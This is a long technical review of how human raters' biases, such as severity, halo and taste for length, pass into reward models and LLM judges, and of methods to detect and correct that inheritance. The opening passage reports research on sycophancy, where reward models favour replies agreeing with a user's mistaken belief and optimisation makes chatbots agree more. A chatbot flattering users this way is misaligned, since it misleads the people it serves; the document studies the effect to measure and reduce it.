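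When a developer uses the reward to train another model, sycophancy rises under weak optimisation, where training moves the model only slightly, if agreement has the higher average reward. The size of the rise depends on how undecided the model was before training. If training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.22, a model that agreed with the false belief 50% of the time would do so 55% of the time, but one that agreed 2% of the time would reach only 2.4%. Under strong optimisation, a few replies with extremely high rewards can matter more than the averages, so sycophancy can fall even when agreement has the higher average reward.

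Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-reward reply from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

This supports the step from reward to behaviour. The step from raters to reward still depends on the theorem, because the experiment didn't measure the bias in the labels that trained those reward models. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the replies, since that person may hold the mistaken belief.

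### A proposal to audit raters' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress changes which replies raters prefer. They suggest that a strained rater may favour a reply that offers immediate, unconditional comfort over one that moves on to practical help. Unlike severity, such a drift in taste wouldn't cancel out when a rater compares two replies.

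They assume, for illustration, that strained raters supply 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. An even choice then becomes a 53% preference for the comforting reply, which gives it a reward lead of 0.12. When a developer trains a chatbot on this reward, a penalty usually keeps it close to its original behaviour. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/penalty), so a penalty of 0.1 would more than triple them. Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the shift if they worked under the same conditions.

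These numbers are invented, and there is no direct evidence that the effect exists. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that much less is known about people who compare chatbot replies. Nobody has measured how strongly these raters' judgements correlate, and public datasets usually lack records of workload, breaks or earlier exposure. Testing the most direct prediction, that raters favour unconditional comfort more as they see more distressing content, requires data that only companies and their contractors hold.

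The planned pilot would compare three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B from successive stages of its training. Each would answer 200 prompts five times, and the researchers would measure features such as how early a reply offers comfort and how much practical help follows. The pilot would test whether these measurements are reliable, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it cannot identify rater stress as a cause. GPT-4o also supplied preference ratings for one of the training stages, so a rise in comforting replies after that stage could reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

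### Differences between safety raters

There is better evidence that people apply different standards to safety. Niu and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model to part of DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. They randomly selected five raters and 100 conversations, and used the raters' answers (no, unsure or yes) to six questions on topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation.

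The five raters' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, where a higher severity means that the rater finds less harm. When the most lenient rater is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring answers, the most severe rater would give the one indicating more harm only 8% of the time. Pairs of raters gave identical answers 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the pair.

Each rater's infit was close to 1 (0.89 to 1.16), so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The raters seem to have applied different standards fairly consistently. However, the six questions didn't form a single scale of harm, so one severity figure per rater is a simplification. Five people are also too few to estimate how much the other 118 differ.

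DICES raters judged one conversation at a time, so a safety classifier trained on such labels could inherit their average severity. Niu and colleagues found differences among the raters but didn't train a model to test whether it would inherit them.

### Missing annotator identities

Estimates like these are possible because DICES records who gave each rating and has everyone rate the same conversations. Most public preference data carry no annotator identity. What researchers can learn about raters depends on what a dataset records:

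| Information recorded | What researchers can estimate |
| --- | --- |
| The chosen reply only | The pool's overall preference |
| Annotator identities, with several people judging the same pairs | Differences between raters, with taste and error partly mixed |
| The same annotator's repeated choices on the same pair | Taste separately from error |
| The time of each choice | Drift, if annotator identities are also available |

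Collecting more anonymous choices makes the estimate of the pool's overall preference more precise, but doesn't show how much raters differ. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items their checks require.

PRISM links its ratings to individual users, which makes it one of the few public sources for studying differences in taste. OpenAI's summarisation data also link ratings to individuals, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the data to estimate each rater's severity. But they analysed quality scores, while the project's reward model was trained on paired choices, so their estimates are of little use for identifying which of the raters' errors that model inherited.

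## Tests that can show a judge's error came from its raters

Comparing a trained judge with a human panel can show that both make the same errors. To show that the judge's errors came from the panel, a researcher has to change the training ratings and see whether the judge's errors change too, or at least know whose ratings the judge learned from.

### Retraining the judge on different raters

The most direct test is to train several versions of a judge that differ only in who supplied the ratings. Suppose two panels have scored the same 2,000 essays, and panel B's average is 0.40 points below panel A's. A developer trains judges on each panel's scores and has them score the same new essays. If the judges trained on panel B's scores average 0.32 points lower than those trained on panel A's, then 80% of the difference in severity (0.32/0.40) has passed from the raters to the judges.

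Some of the 0.32 could be training noise, so the developer trains five judges on each panel's scores, using a different random seed for each judge. If the averages of judges trained on the same panel have a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap between the two groups has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/5), or about 0.03. The gap is ten times that size, so training noise can't explain it. The share the judges inherited is less certain and could be from about 65% to 95%.

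Two panels may also differ in ways other than severity. With more panels, the developer can check whether the judges' severity follows the raters' severity throughout:

| Training panel | Raters' average | Judges' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.20 | 6.15 |
| 2 | 6.10 | 6.10 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 5.90 | 5.92 |
| 5 | 5.80 | 5.83 |

A regression on these invented figures gives:

judges' average = 6.00 + 0.82 × (raters' average − 6.00)

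A slope of 1 would mean that the judges fully inherit differences in severity, and a slope of 0 would mean that they inherit none. If the prompt made every judge half a point harsher, the 6.00 at the start of the equation would become 5.50, but the slope would still be 0.82. Any constant harshness from pretraining would also leave the slope unchanged.

The underlying language model can still affect the slope, since training may change some models' original standards less than others'. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen still differed in their values from those built on Llama or Gemma after training on the same 100,000 preferences. A slope measured with one base model and one amount of data may therefore not hold for a different model or amount.

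The same design works for other rater effects, with a different measurement for each:

| Effect | How the training panels differ | What to measure on new work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Average score on the same essays | Judge's average score |
| Centrality | How much they avoid the ends of the scale | Spread of the judge's scores |
| Halo | How strongly their residuals correlate across criteria | The same correlations in the judge's scores |
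| Idiosyncrasy | Liking for a particular feature, such as an opening quotation | Score gap between two versions of an essay, with and without the feature |

Centrality needs an extra check of how well the judges rank essays, because noisy ratings also narrow a judge's range of scores through shrinkage. If one panel is merely less consistent, the judges trained on it will probably rank essays worse too. Halo estimates depend on which other raters are in the analysis, so every judge's scores have to go into the same analysis with the same other raters.

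### Retraining experiments outside essay scoring

*The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training* (Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this kind on medical images. Two specialists had each outlined the multiple sclerosis lesions in the same 21 brain scans. The researchers trained identical networks on each specialist's outlines, repeating the training several times to average out the effect of random starting values. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is 1 when two outlines coincide.

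| Network learned from | Overlap with rater 1 | Overlap with rater 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Rater 2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Each network better matched the rater whose outlines it was trained on. Both networks used the same scans and architecture, so the outlines must have caused the difference between them. Rater 1, the less experienced of the two, marked a smaller total lesion volume than rater 2 in 15 of the 21 scans. The network trained on rater 1's outlines marked a smaller volume than the other network in 20 of the 21.

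A network that averages out a rater's random errors would show the rater's bias more consistently, as happened here. Averaging would not make the bias larger, but Shwartzman and colleagues report that the bias grew in a second set of scans, of brain haemorrhages, possibly because a network that picks the likelier label for each point in a scan can turn a mild bias into a strong one.

A retraining test can also find very little. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity on a five-option scale. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a mixture, each with a new random sample of raters. On average, women rated comments 0.043 points less toxic than men.

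The table shows the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught, which depends on whose ratings define "toxic".

| Classifiers trained on | Toxic according to men | Toxic according to women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men's ratings | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Women's ratings | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Changing the training raters shifted the catch rate by 0.01, while changing the raters who supplied the test labels shifted it by 0.04. The small effect of the training raters doesn't rule out inheritance, because the two groups hardly differed in severity and the catch rate measures severity only indirectly. The words that both sets of classifiers treated as most offensive tended to carry more weight in the classifiers trained on men's labels, so those classifiers may have inherited some of the difference. A stronger test would use panels that differ widely in severity and compare the classifiers' average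 scores.

### Raters with known biases

A researcher who can't find rater panels that differ enough can ask raters to score with a bias. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) had ten ordinary raters and five deliberately biased ones score the same 134 essays from 1 to 5 over four days. Uto told the five to become stricter each day, to become more lenient each day, to alternate between the two, to use mainly 2, 3 and 4, or to use mainly 1, 3 and 5.

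The estimates show that people can follow such instructions. On a scale where essay quality has a standard deviation of 1, the rater told to become stricter rose in severity from −1.19 to 0.32, and the one told to become more lenient fell from 0.73 to −0.03. The planted centrality was less distinct. The thresholds of the rater told to favour the middle scores spanned 3.10 on the same scale, but five of the ten ordinary raters had wider spans.

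Uto collected these scores to test a model of drift and did not train a judge on them. A training experiment would need many more essays, a rater who is equally severe throughout, a stronger instruction about centrality and, to cover halo, separate scores for each criterion.

Editing existing scores is cheaper than running the experiment with real people, and it changes only one effect. For example, an edit could subtract half a point from each score or move every criterion score 30% closer to the essay's average. But a judge that inherits an artificial half-point deduction might not inherit a human habit that depends on something missing from the text, so the experiment is still worth running.

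### Estimating the effect of each rating without retraining

Retraining a large judge dozens of times takes a lot of compute. An influence function avoids this by using the gradients of the judge's loss to estimate how the judge's errors on a chosen set of test cases would change if one training example counted slightly more.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to a reward model trained on 15,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. They planted a bias towards length by reversing 6.6% of the labels so that the longer reply won. They then estimated how labels influenced the model on test comparisons in which the better reply was also concise. A randomly chosen reversed label had a more harmful estimated influence than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time. For a planted bias towards sycophancy,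 the figure was 71%.

They then searched the original labels for length bias. People who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels picked at random. If the data recorded who gave each label, a developer could add up the estimates for each rater and see whose ratings contributed most to an error.

The method needs test cases without the suspected bias. Fifty were enough in this experiment, but using test cases from a different dataset lowered the detection figure to 62%. The calculation is also an approximation, and its error may grow with model size. Min and colleagues note that checking it exactly is infeasible for large language models. Confirming the result still requires retraining without the suspect ratings.

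### Comparing raters inside and outside the training set

A developer who can't retrain the judge but knows who supplied its training ratings can compare its preferences with those of its raters and those of similar raters whose ratings weren't used in training. If the judge inherited its raters' preferences, it should match them more closely than it matches the other group's.

Suppose a developer has ten comparable raters and picks five at random to supply the training scores. All ten raters and the judge then score a set of new essays. The developer subtracts each essay's estimated quality and each rater's severity from the scores, then correlates the judge's residuals with each rater's. In this invented example, the average correlation is 0.20 for the five raters who supplied training scores and 0.08 for the other five.

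Tastes that most people share, and anything the judge picked up from pretraining, the rubric or the prompt, would produce some correlation with both groups. None of these would make the judge agree more with the five people whose ratings it learned from, so the extra 0.12 in correlation is evidence of inheritance.

Chance might also have produced the gap. There are 252 ways to choose five raters out of ten, and the developer can calculate the gap for each. If the real split gives one of the 12 largest gaps, the probability of that happening by chance is under 5%.

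The quality estimates should come from raters in neither group. If they came from the five training raters, those raters' tastes would count as quality, and subtracting the estimates would hide the effect. The essays must also be new to the judge, which might otherwise have memorised their scores.

Large panels make the test weak. In the invented G study with variances of 0.25 for idiosyncrasy and 0.15 for error, a judge that learned all of its panel's average taste would have a residual correlation with each training rater of:

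√((0.25/number of raters) / 0.40)

This is 0.35 for five raters and 0.13 for forty, and real figures would be lower because the text predicts only part of any rater's taste. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator? (2019)* found a much larger effect in a related setting. It split language datasets so that nobody who wrote the test examples had written any of the training examples, and the models failed to generalise to the test examples. But these people were writing examples, which give a model far more of a person's habits to learn than scores do.

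The test can't detect severity, which the calculation removes, or an error that both groups share. Raters who work for the same company may share many errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Outside raters from another company would help reveal a company-wide error, but they might also differ in training, pay or language, any of which could produce a gap.

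### Scoring a common anchor set

A developer who doesn't know who trained the judge can have the judge and a panel score the same works, then estimate everyone's severity with one many-facet Rasch model (MFRM). This test needs the least data, because the raters only have to score some works in common. In Uto's simulations, the typical error in estimating a rater's severity on a given day was 0.17 when every rater scored every essay and 0.28 when each essay had only two raters.

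An anchor set can show a judge's error, but not what caused it. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, the model trained on human scores was far closer to the raters than GPT-4 was, but the two models also differed in design, pretraining and instructions, so the gap can't be attributed to training on human scores alone.

Scoring the anchor set before and after training gives better evidence. Suppose a language model has a severity of −0.60 logits before training, its training panel has a severity of 0.40, and the model ends up at 0.25 with the same prompt. It has closed 0.85 logits of the 1-logit gap between it and the panel. Pretraining and the prompt can't explain the move, because neither changed. But training on anyone's scores might have made this model harsher, perhaps by making it follow the rubric more literally. Training another copy on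 a more lenient panel's scores (a retraining test) would show whether the move came from this panel's severity.

Anchor scores from a single trained version of the judge can't always separate inherited centrality from shrinkage either.

### Reliability figures that depend on the answers

Correlation and QWK can't show where an error came from, and neither can several reliability statistics that developers have borrowed from educational testing. One of them is KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks the things they are applied to. If a judge checks each answer for K points:

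KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

Here p is the share of answers that contain a given point. The formula has no term for the judge. Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that KR-20 mostly describes the bank of answers. To demonstrate this, Zhu built a bank of answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on each of ten points was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them.

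On the correct verdicts, p averaged 0.55, and the ten values of p(1 − p) add up to about 2.47. The total scores had a variance of 4.67, so KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52. KR-20 was also 0.52 on Claude's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong. Since a judge that never errs would get the same value, 0.52 is not a measure of Claude's reliability.

In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. KR-20 also depends on how the errors are distributed. Random errors at Claude's rates would have lowered it to 0.47, but Claude's mistakes clustered in particular answers, which raised it again. The close match between the two values of 0.52 was therefore partly luck. A judge and its raters can have the same KR-20 without making the same errors, so a match doesn't show that the raters' errors caused the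 judge's.

Zhu found a similar problem with the dependability index for a pass mark, which compares how far true scores and observed scores lie from that mark:

dependability = average squared distance of true scores / average squared distance of observed scores

It lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to mistake for the probability of a correct decision.

| Points needed to pass | Claude's correct pass-or-fail decisions | Dependability, Claude's verdicts | Dependability, correct verdicts |
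| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 96% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Error-free verdicts score only 0.54 to 0.68 on the index because it treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list, and a different ten might have given a different total. At pass marks of 4 and 5 points, Claude's verdicts score higher than the error-free ones.

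Zhu recommends calculating every such statistic on correct verdicts as well, and reporting the judge's error rates directly. Claude credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed only 0.1% of those they contained, so its errors were almost all lenient. Where no correct verdicts exist, a developer can reword the instructions several times and measure how much the scores change. This shows how sensitive the judge is to wording, but it doesn't show where the judge's standards came from.

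### How many human raters a judge is worth

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) propose a more intuitive measure called rater equivalence, which is the size of the smallest human panel whose combined judgement scores better than the judge. To calculate it, a researcher sets one rater aside as the reference, combines the ratings of one, two, three or more others, and measures how well each panel predicts the reference rater. The researcher repeats this with different reference raters and finds where the judge's average score falls on the resulting curve. In one of their examples, the judge is equivalent to 1.96 raters, just short of a panel of two.

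Combining the panel's ratings with a crude method such as a majority vote can waste information and make the panel look worse, which makes the judge seem to match a larger panel than it does. Resnick and colleagues therefore provide a method of combining ratings that is provably optimal for one common scoring rule.

Rater equivalence still can't distinguish an accurate judge from one that shares its raters' errors. The paper on rater equivalence gives the example of human labels that are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier would agree with 90% of the labels. So would a classifier that copied every wrong label and made its own mistakes on another 10% of the items, although it would be right only 80% of the time.

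A shared error can even make the worse judge look better. In the invented G study, suppose again that 0.10 of the apparent quality variance of 0.50 is a liking for length that all the raters share. With correlation as the score, the curve looks like this:

| Compared with one further rater | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| One rater | 0.56 |
| Average of two raters | 0.63 |
| Average of three raters | 0.66 |
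| Average of four raters | 0.68 |
| Judge that measures quality perfectly and ignores length | 0.67 |
| Judge that also shares the raters' liking for length | 0.75 |

The unbiased judge performs about as well as a panel of 3.2 raters. The biased judge outperforms a human panel of any size, because adding people only brings the panel's average closer to the same shared error.

The result also depends on which rater serves as the reference. In the earlier example, a judge that had learned all of one rater's tastes correlated at 0.91 with that rater and at 0.61 with anyone else. It would predict that rater better than any panel of other people, but it would predict anyone else only about as well as 1.7 raters would. If the training rater was otherwise comparable to the rest, a large gap between these two results would show inheritance, though neither result would on its own.

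## Correcting rater effects before, during and after training

A developer can correct for rater effects by adjusting the ratings before training a judge on them, by giving the judge information about its raters during training, or by adjusting the finished judge's scores. Adjusting the scores requires no record of who rated what, so it is often the only option for someone using a judge that another company trained. It also works on severity that came from the prompt or from pretraining, because it corrects the judge's errors whatever their cause.

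### Adjusting the ratings before training

If a dataset records who gave each rating, a developer can estimate each rater's severity and remove its effect before training, as Uto and Okano did with essay scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish made a similar adjustment to the quality scores from OpenAI's summarisation project. Fifteen raters had used a 1-to-7 scale to score summaries of news articles for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: human writers, the first three sentences of each article, and 17 language-model set-ups.

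At least two raters scored 371 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by QWK, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These figures are low partly because the raters gave the top score so often that their scores varied little. Two raters gave exactly the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time.

The researchers fitted an MFRM with separate thresholds for each rater. Raters 4, 10 and 12 tended to be severe, and raters 2, 6 and 8 lenient. Rater 10 also overused the middle of the scale. The adjustment changed which language models came out on top:

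| Basis of the ranking | Leading language models, best first |
| --- | --- |
| Average raw scores | T5, supervised model, larger human-feedback model |
| Rasch model without rater terms | T5, larger human-feedback model, supervised model |
| Rasch model with rater terms | Two human-feedback models, T5, supervised model |

OpenAI trained the human-feedback models with a reward model and trained the supervised model on human-written summaries of similar articles. After the adjustment, the two human-feedback models also ranked above the human-written summaries.

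Rater effects may not explain all of this change. One human-feedback model had already moved up in the version without rater terms. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each system's summaries, because they couldn't estimate a joint model that included the system as a facet. Separate models can have different zero points, so part of a gap between two systems may come from that difference. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which should have spread a severe rater's influence fairly evenly over the systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept and want a larger sample to confirm it. They didn't train a judge on the adjusted scores.

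Adjusting scores for rater effects also requires the original ratings. One recommendation is to have three to five raters per piece of work, with enough overlap to connect all the raters. *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?* couldn't adjust the scores for its ASAP essays because the dataset provided only a single agreed score per trait.

A better estimate of the right label doesn't guarantee a better model either. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) used six datasets in which crowd workers had labelled items whose correct answers were known, such as the species of an animal in a photograph. Their simplest model sets the log-odds of a correct label equal to the worker's ability minus the item's difficulty. They estimated the abilities without using the correct answers, and on five of the six datasets these estimates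 closely matched the ones they got using the answers.

They then used the estimates to train classifiers, and compared these and other methods of learning from crowds against simply training on the majority label. Some methods improved F1, a common measure of accuracy, but none significantly improved both F1 and calibration, which is how well a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The majority label was already correct for 70% to 99% of items, depending on the dataset, so some datasets had few errors to correct. The researchers also didn't tune the training settings for each method, and doing so might have changed the results.

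### Giving the model each rater's severity

A developer can also leave severity in the ratings and give the model each rater's severity as an input. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, a lenient rater passed a work with probability 0.73 and a severe rater with probability 0.50. A model given only the text can do no better than predict about 0.62 for both. If it also receives the rater's severity, it can learn both probabilities. To score new work, the developer can enter the average severity, or other values to see how a stricter or more lenient rater would probably respond.

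In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues built a network of this kind from the hate-speech ratings that Sachdeva and Boudol later used to audit language models. Each annotator answered the ten questions about 26 comments, six of them from a reference set. The researchers distributed the other comments so that the annotators' batches overlapped, which let an MFRM estimate all the annotators' severity on one scale.

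The network is based on the language model RoBERTa and receives a comment's text and an annotator's estimated severity. It predicts that annotator's answers to the ten questions, and the Rasch equation combines these predictions into one continuous hatefulness score. The table compares two versions of this network with a network that predicts the score directly.

| What the network predicts | Correlation with the Rasch score | Average error |
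| --- | --- | --- |
| The hatefulness score directly | 0.839 | 0.861 |
| Ten answers, treated as ordered | 0.841 | 0.858 |
| Ten answers, treated as unordered categories | 0.843 | 0.849 |

The gain from 0.839 to 0.843 is small, and it doesn't show how much the severity input helped. The network that scored 0.843 also predicted ten answers instead of one score, and Kennedy and colleagues didn't report results for the same network without the severity input. The direct network learned to predict scores that an MFRM had already adjusted for severity, so it wasn't an unadjusted baseline.

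A single severity figure also assumes that an annotator's standard stays the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a rater's judgements may vary with the conditions of the work. If an annotator becomes harsher late in a shift, the network would need the time of each rating, or a separate severity estimate for each part of the shift.

### Giving each annotator a bias term

Overall severity cancels when people compare two replies, so a correction for preference data has to deal with annotators' tastes. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add such a correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. In DPO, a reply's reward depends on how much more likely training has made it than it was in the starting model. The new method adds a term for the annotator:

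log-odds of preferring A = reward of A − reward of B + bias × (feature of A − feature of B)

The feature is a trait the developer suspects annotators favour, such as being long. It equals 1 for a reply with that trait and 0 otherwise, so the bias term disappears if both replies are long or both are short.

Suppose an annotator has a bias of 1 towards long replies and compares a long reply with an equally good short one. The probability of choosing the long reply is 0.73. DPO changes the chatbot more when a choice was less expected. Without a bias term, both choices have a probability of 0.50 and get equal weight. Adding the term reduces the weight to 0.27 if the annotator chooses the long reply, because the bias already explains much of that choice, and increases it to 0.73 if the annotator chooses the short one.

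The researchers first tested the method on planted biases. They ended each reply with a signature whose first name suggested a woman or a man, and a Black or a white person. Sixty simulated annotators then chose between the replies, with average biases of about 1 each towards woman-coded names and Black-coded names. The table shows how likely the chatbots were to sign with the favoured kind of name. The ranges cover two versions of the method, one with a single shared bias term and one with a term for each annotator.

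| Model and type of name | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with bias terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, woman-coded | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Black-coded | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, woman-coded | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Black-coded | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.55 to 0.56 |

The bias terms removed 81% to 95% of the shift. The ordinary DPO column is also direct evidence that the models inherited the preference from the votes, because the researchers had planted it there and the starting models used both kinds of name about equally often.

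A single shared term worked about as well as sixty separate ones, because the chatbot can learn only the annotators' average bias. A developer without annotator identities can therefore still use the method. Separate terms are more useful for identifying biased annotators, because the estimates correlated at 0.95 and 0.98 with the biases the researchers had planted.

The effect was smaller with real annotators. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 30,847 choices by 227 people, the researchers counted a reply as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other reply. Ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's replies by 96 tokens (words or parts of words) and the larger model's by 68. The bias terms removed 45% to 51% of that increase.

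Removing all of the extra length isn't necessarily the right goal, since a longer answer is sometimes better. The researchers also checked whether each model predicted people's choices better when the replies differed in length than when they didn't, as a model that relies on length would. This gap fell from 13 percentage points with ordinary DPO to between 0 and 2 with the bias terms for the smaller model, and from 9.5 to between 3 and 5 for the larger one. R-DPO, an earlier method built specifically for length, removed 77% to 89% of the extra tokens, but its gap became negative, which suggests that it undervalued long replies.

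The method removes only biases that the developer names. When the researchers named just one of the two planted biases, the other stayed in the chatbot. The experiments trained chatbots, not judges, but Ferrara and colleagues note that the same term can be used when training a reward model.

### Calibrating a finished judge

The simplest correction after training is to have people score a set of anchor essays, measure the average gap between their scores and the judge's, and add that gap to the judge's later scores. If the people average 600 and the judge averages 480, every later score goes up by 120. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this on the twelve judges that had scored Brazilian practice essays out of 1,000 points. The trials weren't preregistered. The table shows the typical error (RMSE) on essays that weren't used as anchors, averaged over the judges.

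| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average gap | 10 | 167 |
| Average gap | 30 | 162 |
| Average gap | 100 | 160 |
| Average and spread | 100 | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays provide most of the improvement. Matching the spread as well as the average did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. Matching percentiles means replacing, say, the judge's 80th-percentile score with the humans' 80th-percentile score. It did worse because, with only 100 essays, it fit quirks of the sample.

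The error stops falling because an offset corrects only average severity:

total error² = average gap² + remaining error²

Amazon's Nova Lite had a total error of 216 points and scored 148 points below the humans on average. Removing that average gap would leave an error of √(216² − 148²) ≈ 157 points. Llama 4 Maverick had a total error of 165 points and an average gap of 40, so the same correction would leave 160. Calibration therefore helps a harsh judge much more than one already near the human average. The remaining error includes the judge's idiosyncrasies, its random variation and the errors in the human scores.

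An offset also can't correct severity that depends on an essay's quality. On two of the four English topics in the audit, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. Adding the same number of points to every score leaves that difference unchanged.

The remaining error matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all cases were essays that the humans passed and Nova Lite failed, and 1% were essays that the humans failed and Nova Lite passed. After calibration on 100 essays, the first share fell to 10% but the second rose to 16%, so 26% of decisions still conflicted with the human scores. Some of these conflicts may be human errors, but Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

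*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a more detailed correction, called Bridge. It assumes that each reply has an underlying human preference score and that measurable features can predict how the judge departs from that score. For example, if a judge gives long replies half a point more than people do, Bridge subtracts half a point from long replies only. It improved six judges' agreement with human ratings on two benchmarks, BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. Bridge can correct only differences between the judge and people, and only those related to features the developer measures.

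### Checking new versions and reducing halo

Calibration applies to one version of a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched versions between two year groups could mistake the lower scores for a fall in standards. In Sunkavalli's trials, calibrating each version on 100 essays removed the false decline on average, though a single calibration would still typically be off by about 7 points.

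A developer can detect such a change without new human scores by having the new version score essays that the old one has already scored. With 20 essays, a statistical test detected four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time and gave false alarms about 5% of the time. It usually missed the other change, the 19-point drop from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6.

That result follows from how much the changes varied from essay to essay, with standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. With 20 essays, the standard error of the average change is between 11 points (47/√20) and 23 points (104/√20), so a 19-point drop is hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting it reliably took about 100 essays. Monitoring QWK instead required human scores and, with 20 essays, detected the 133-point drop only 77% of the time.

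Sunkavalli tested the advice to reduce halo by scoring each criterion in a separate request. Six of the cheaper models scored 125 essays this way. Their median residual correlation, the audit's measure of halo, fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six models. When a model gives all five scores in one reply, it may keep the later scores similar to the earlier ones. Scoring each criterion separately prevents this but takes five times as many requests.

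Scoring each criterion in a separate request can't prevent halo that comes from the essay itself. A fluent opening paragraph appears in all five requests and could raise all five scores. Lower correlations between the scores don't prove that the model distinguishes the criteria better, because independent random variation in each request would also lower them. Comparing the separate scores with expert scores for each criterion would show whether they had become more accurate.

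### When human scores are the wrong target

Calibration treats human scores as the standard, but those scores also contain errors. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines how these errors affect researchers who use a language model's labels to study something else, such as how a television advertisement's style affects its success.

Suppose that each extra point on a storytelling scale really raises an advertisement's sales by 10 units. True storytelling has a variance of 0.6, and a human rater's random errors add 0.4, so the rater's reliability is 0.6. A regression of sales on the rater's scores gives:

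estimated effect = (10 × 0.6) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 6

The random errors shrink the measured effect. A researcher who corrects a model's labels until they give the same result as the human labels will also get 6 instead of 10. Having people rate more advertisements only makes the estimate of 6 more precise.

A second rater can solve this problem if the two raters' errors are independent. The covariance between sales and the second rater's scores is still 10 × 0.6 = 6, but the covariance between the two raters' scores is only 0.6, because independent errors don't contribute to it. Dividing 6 by 0.6 gives the correct effect of 10. If the raters also shared an error with a variance of 0.1 that was unrelated to sales, their covariance would be 0.7 and the estimate would be 8.6.

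The paper tested its argument in simulations and on 10,489 television advertisements with 14,164 human annotations. For some features, especially those people disagreed on most, the language model's uncorrected labels gave results closer to a reliability-adjusted estimate than the human labels did, so correcting the model to match people would have made those results worse.

For a judge that grades essays, the risk depends on the type of calibration. Random human errors largely cancel out in an average over 100 anchor essays, so they have little effect on a plain offset. Matching the spread of human scores is riskier. In the invented G study, quality has a standard deviation of 0.71, but one rater's scores have a standard deviation of 0.95 because they include idiosyncrasy and error. Stretching a perfect judge's scores to match that spread would make the differences between essays about a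 third too large.

### Errors that all the raters share

Ratings alone cannot reveal an error that every rater makes, so adjusting the training scores does not remove harshness shared by the whole panel. A network that is given each rater's severity also reproduces that harshness when it predicts the average rater's answer. If a judge has inherited the panel's harshness and the same panel scores the anchor essays, the average gap between the judge's scores and the panel's will be zero, so calibration will leave the judge's scores unchanged.

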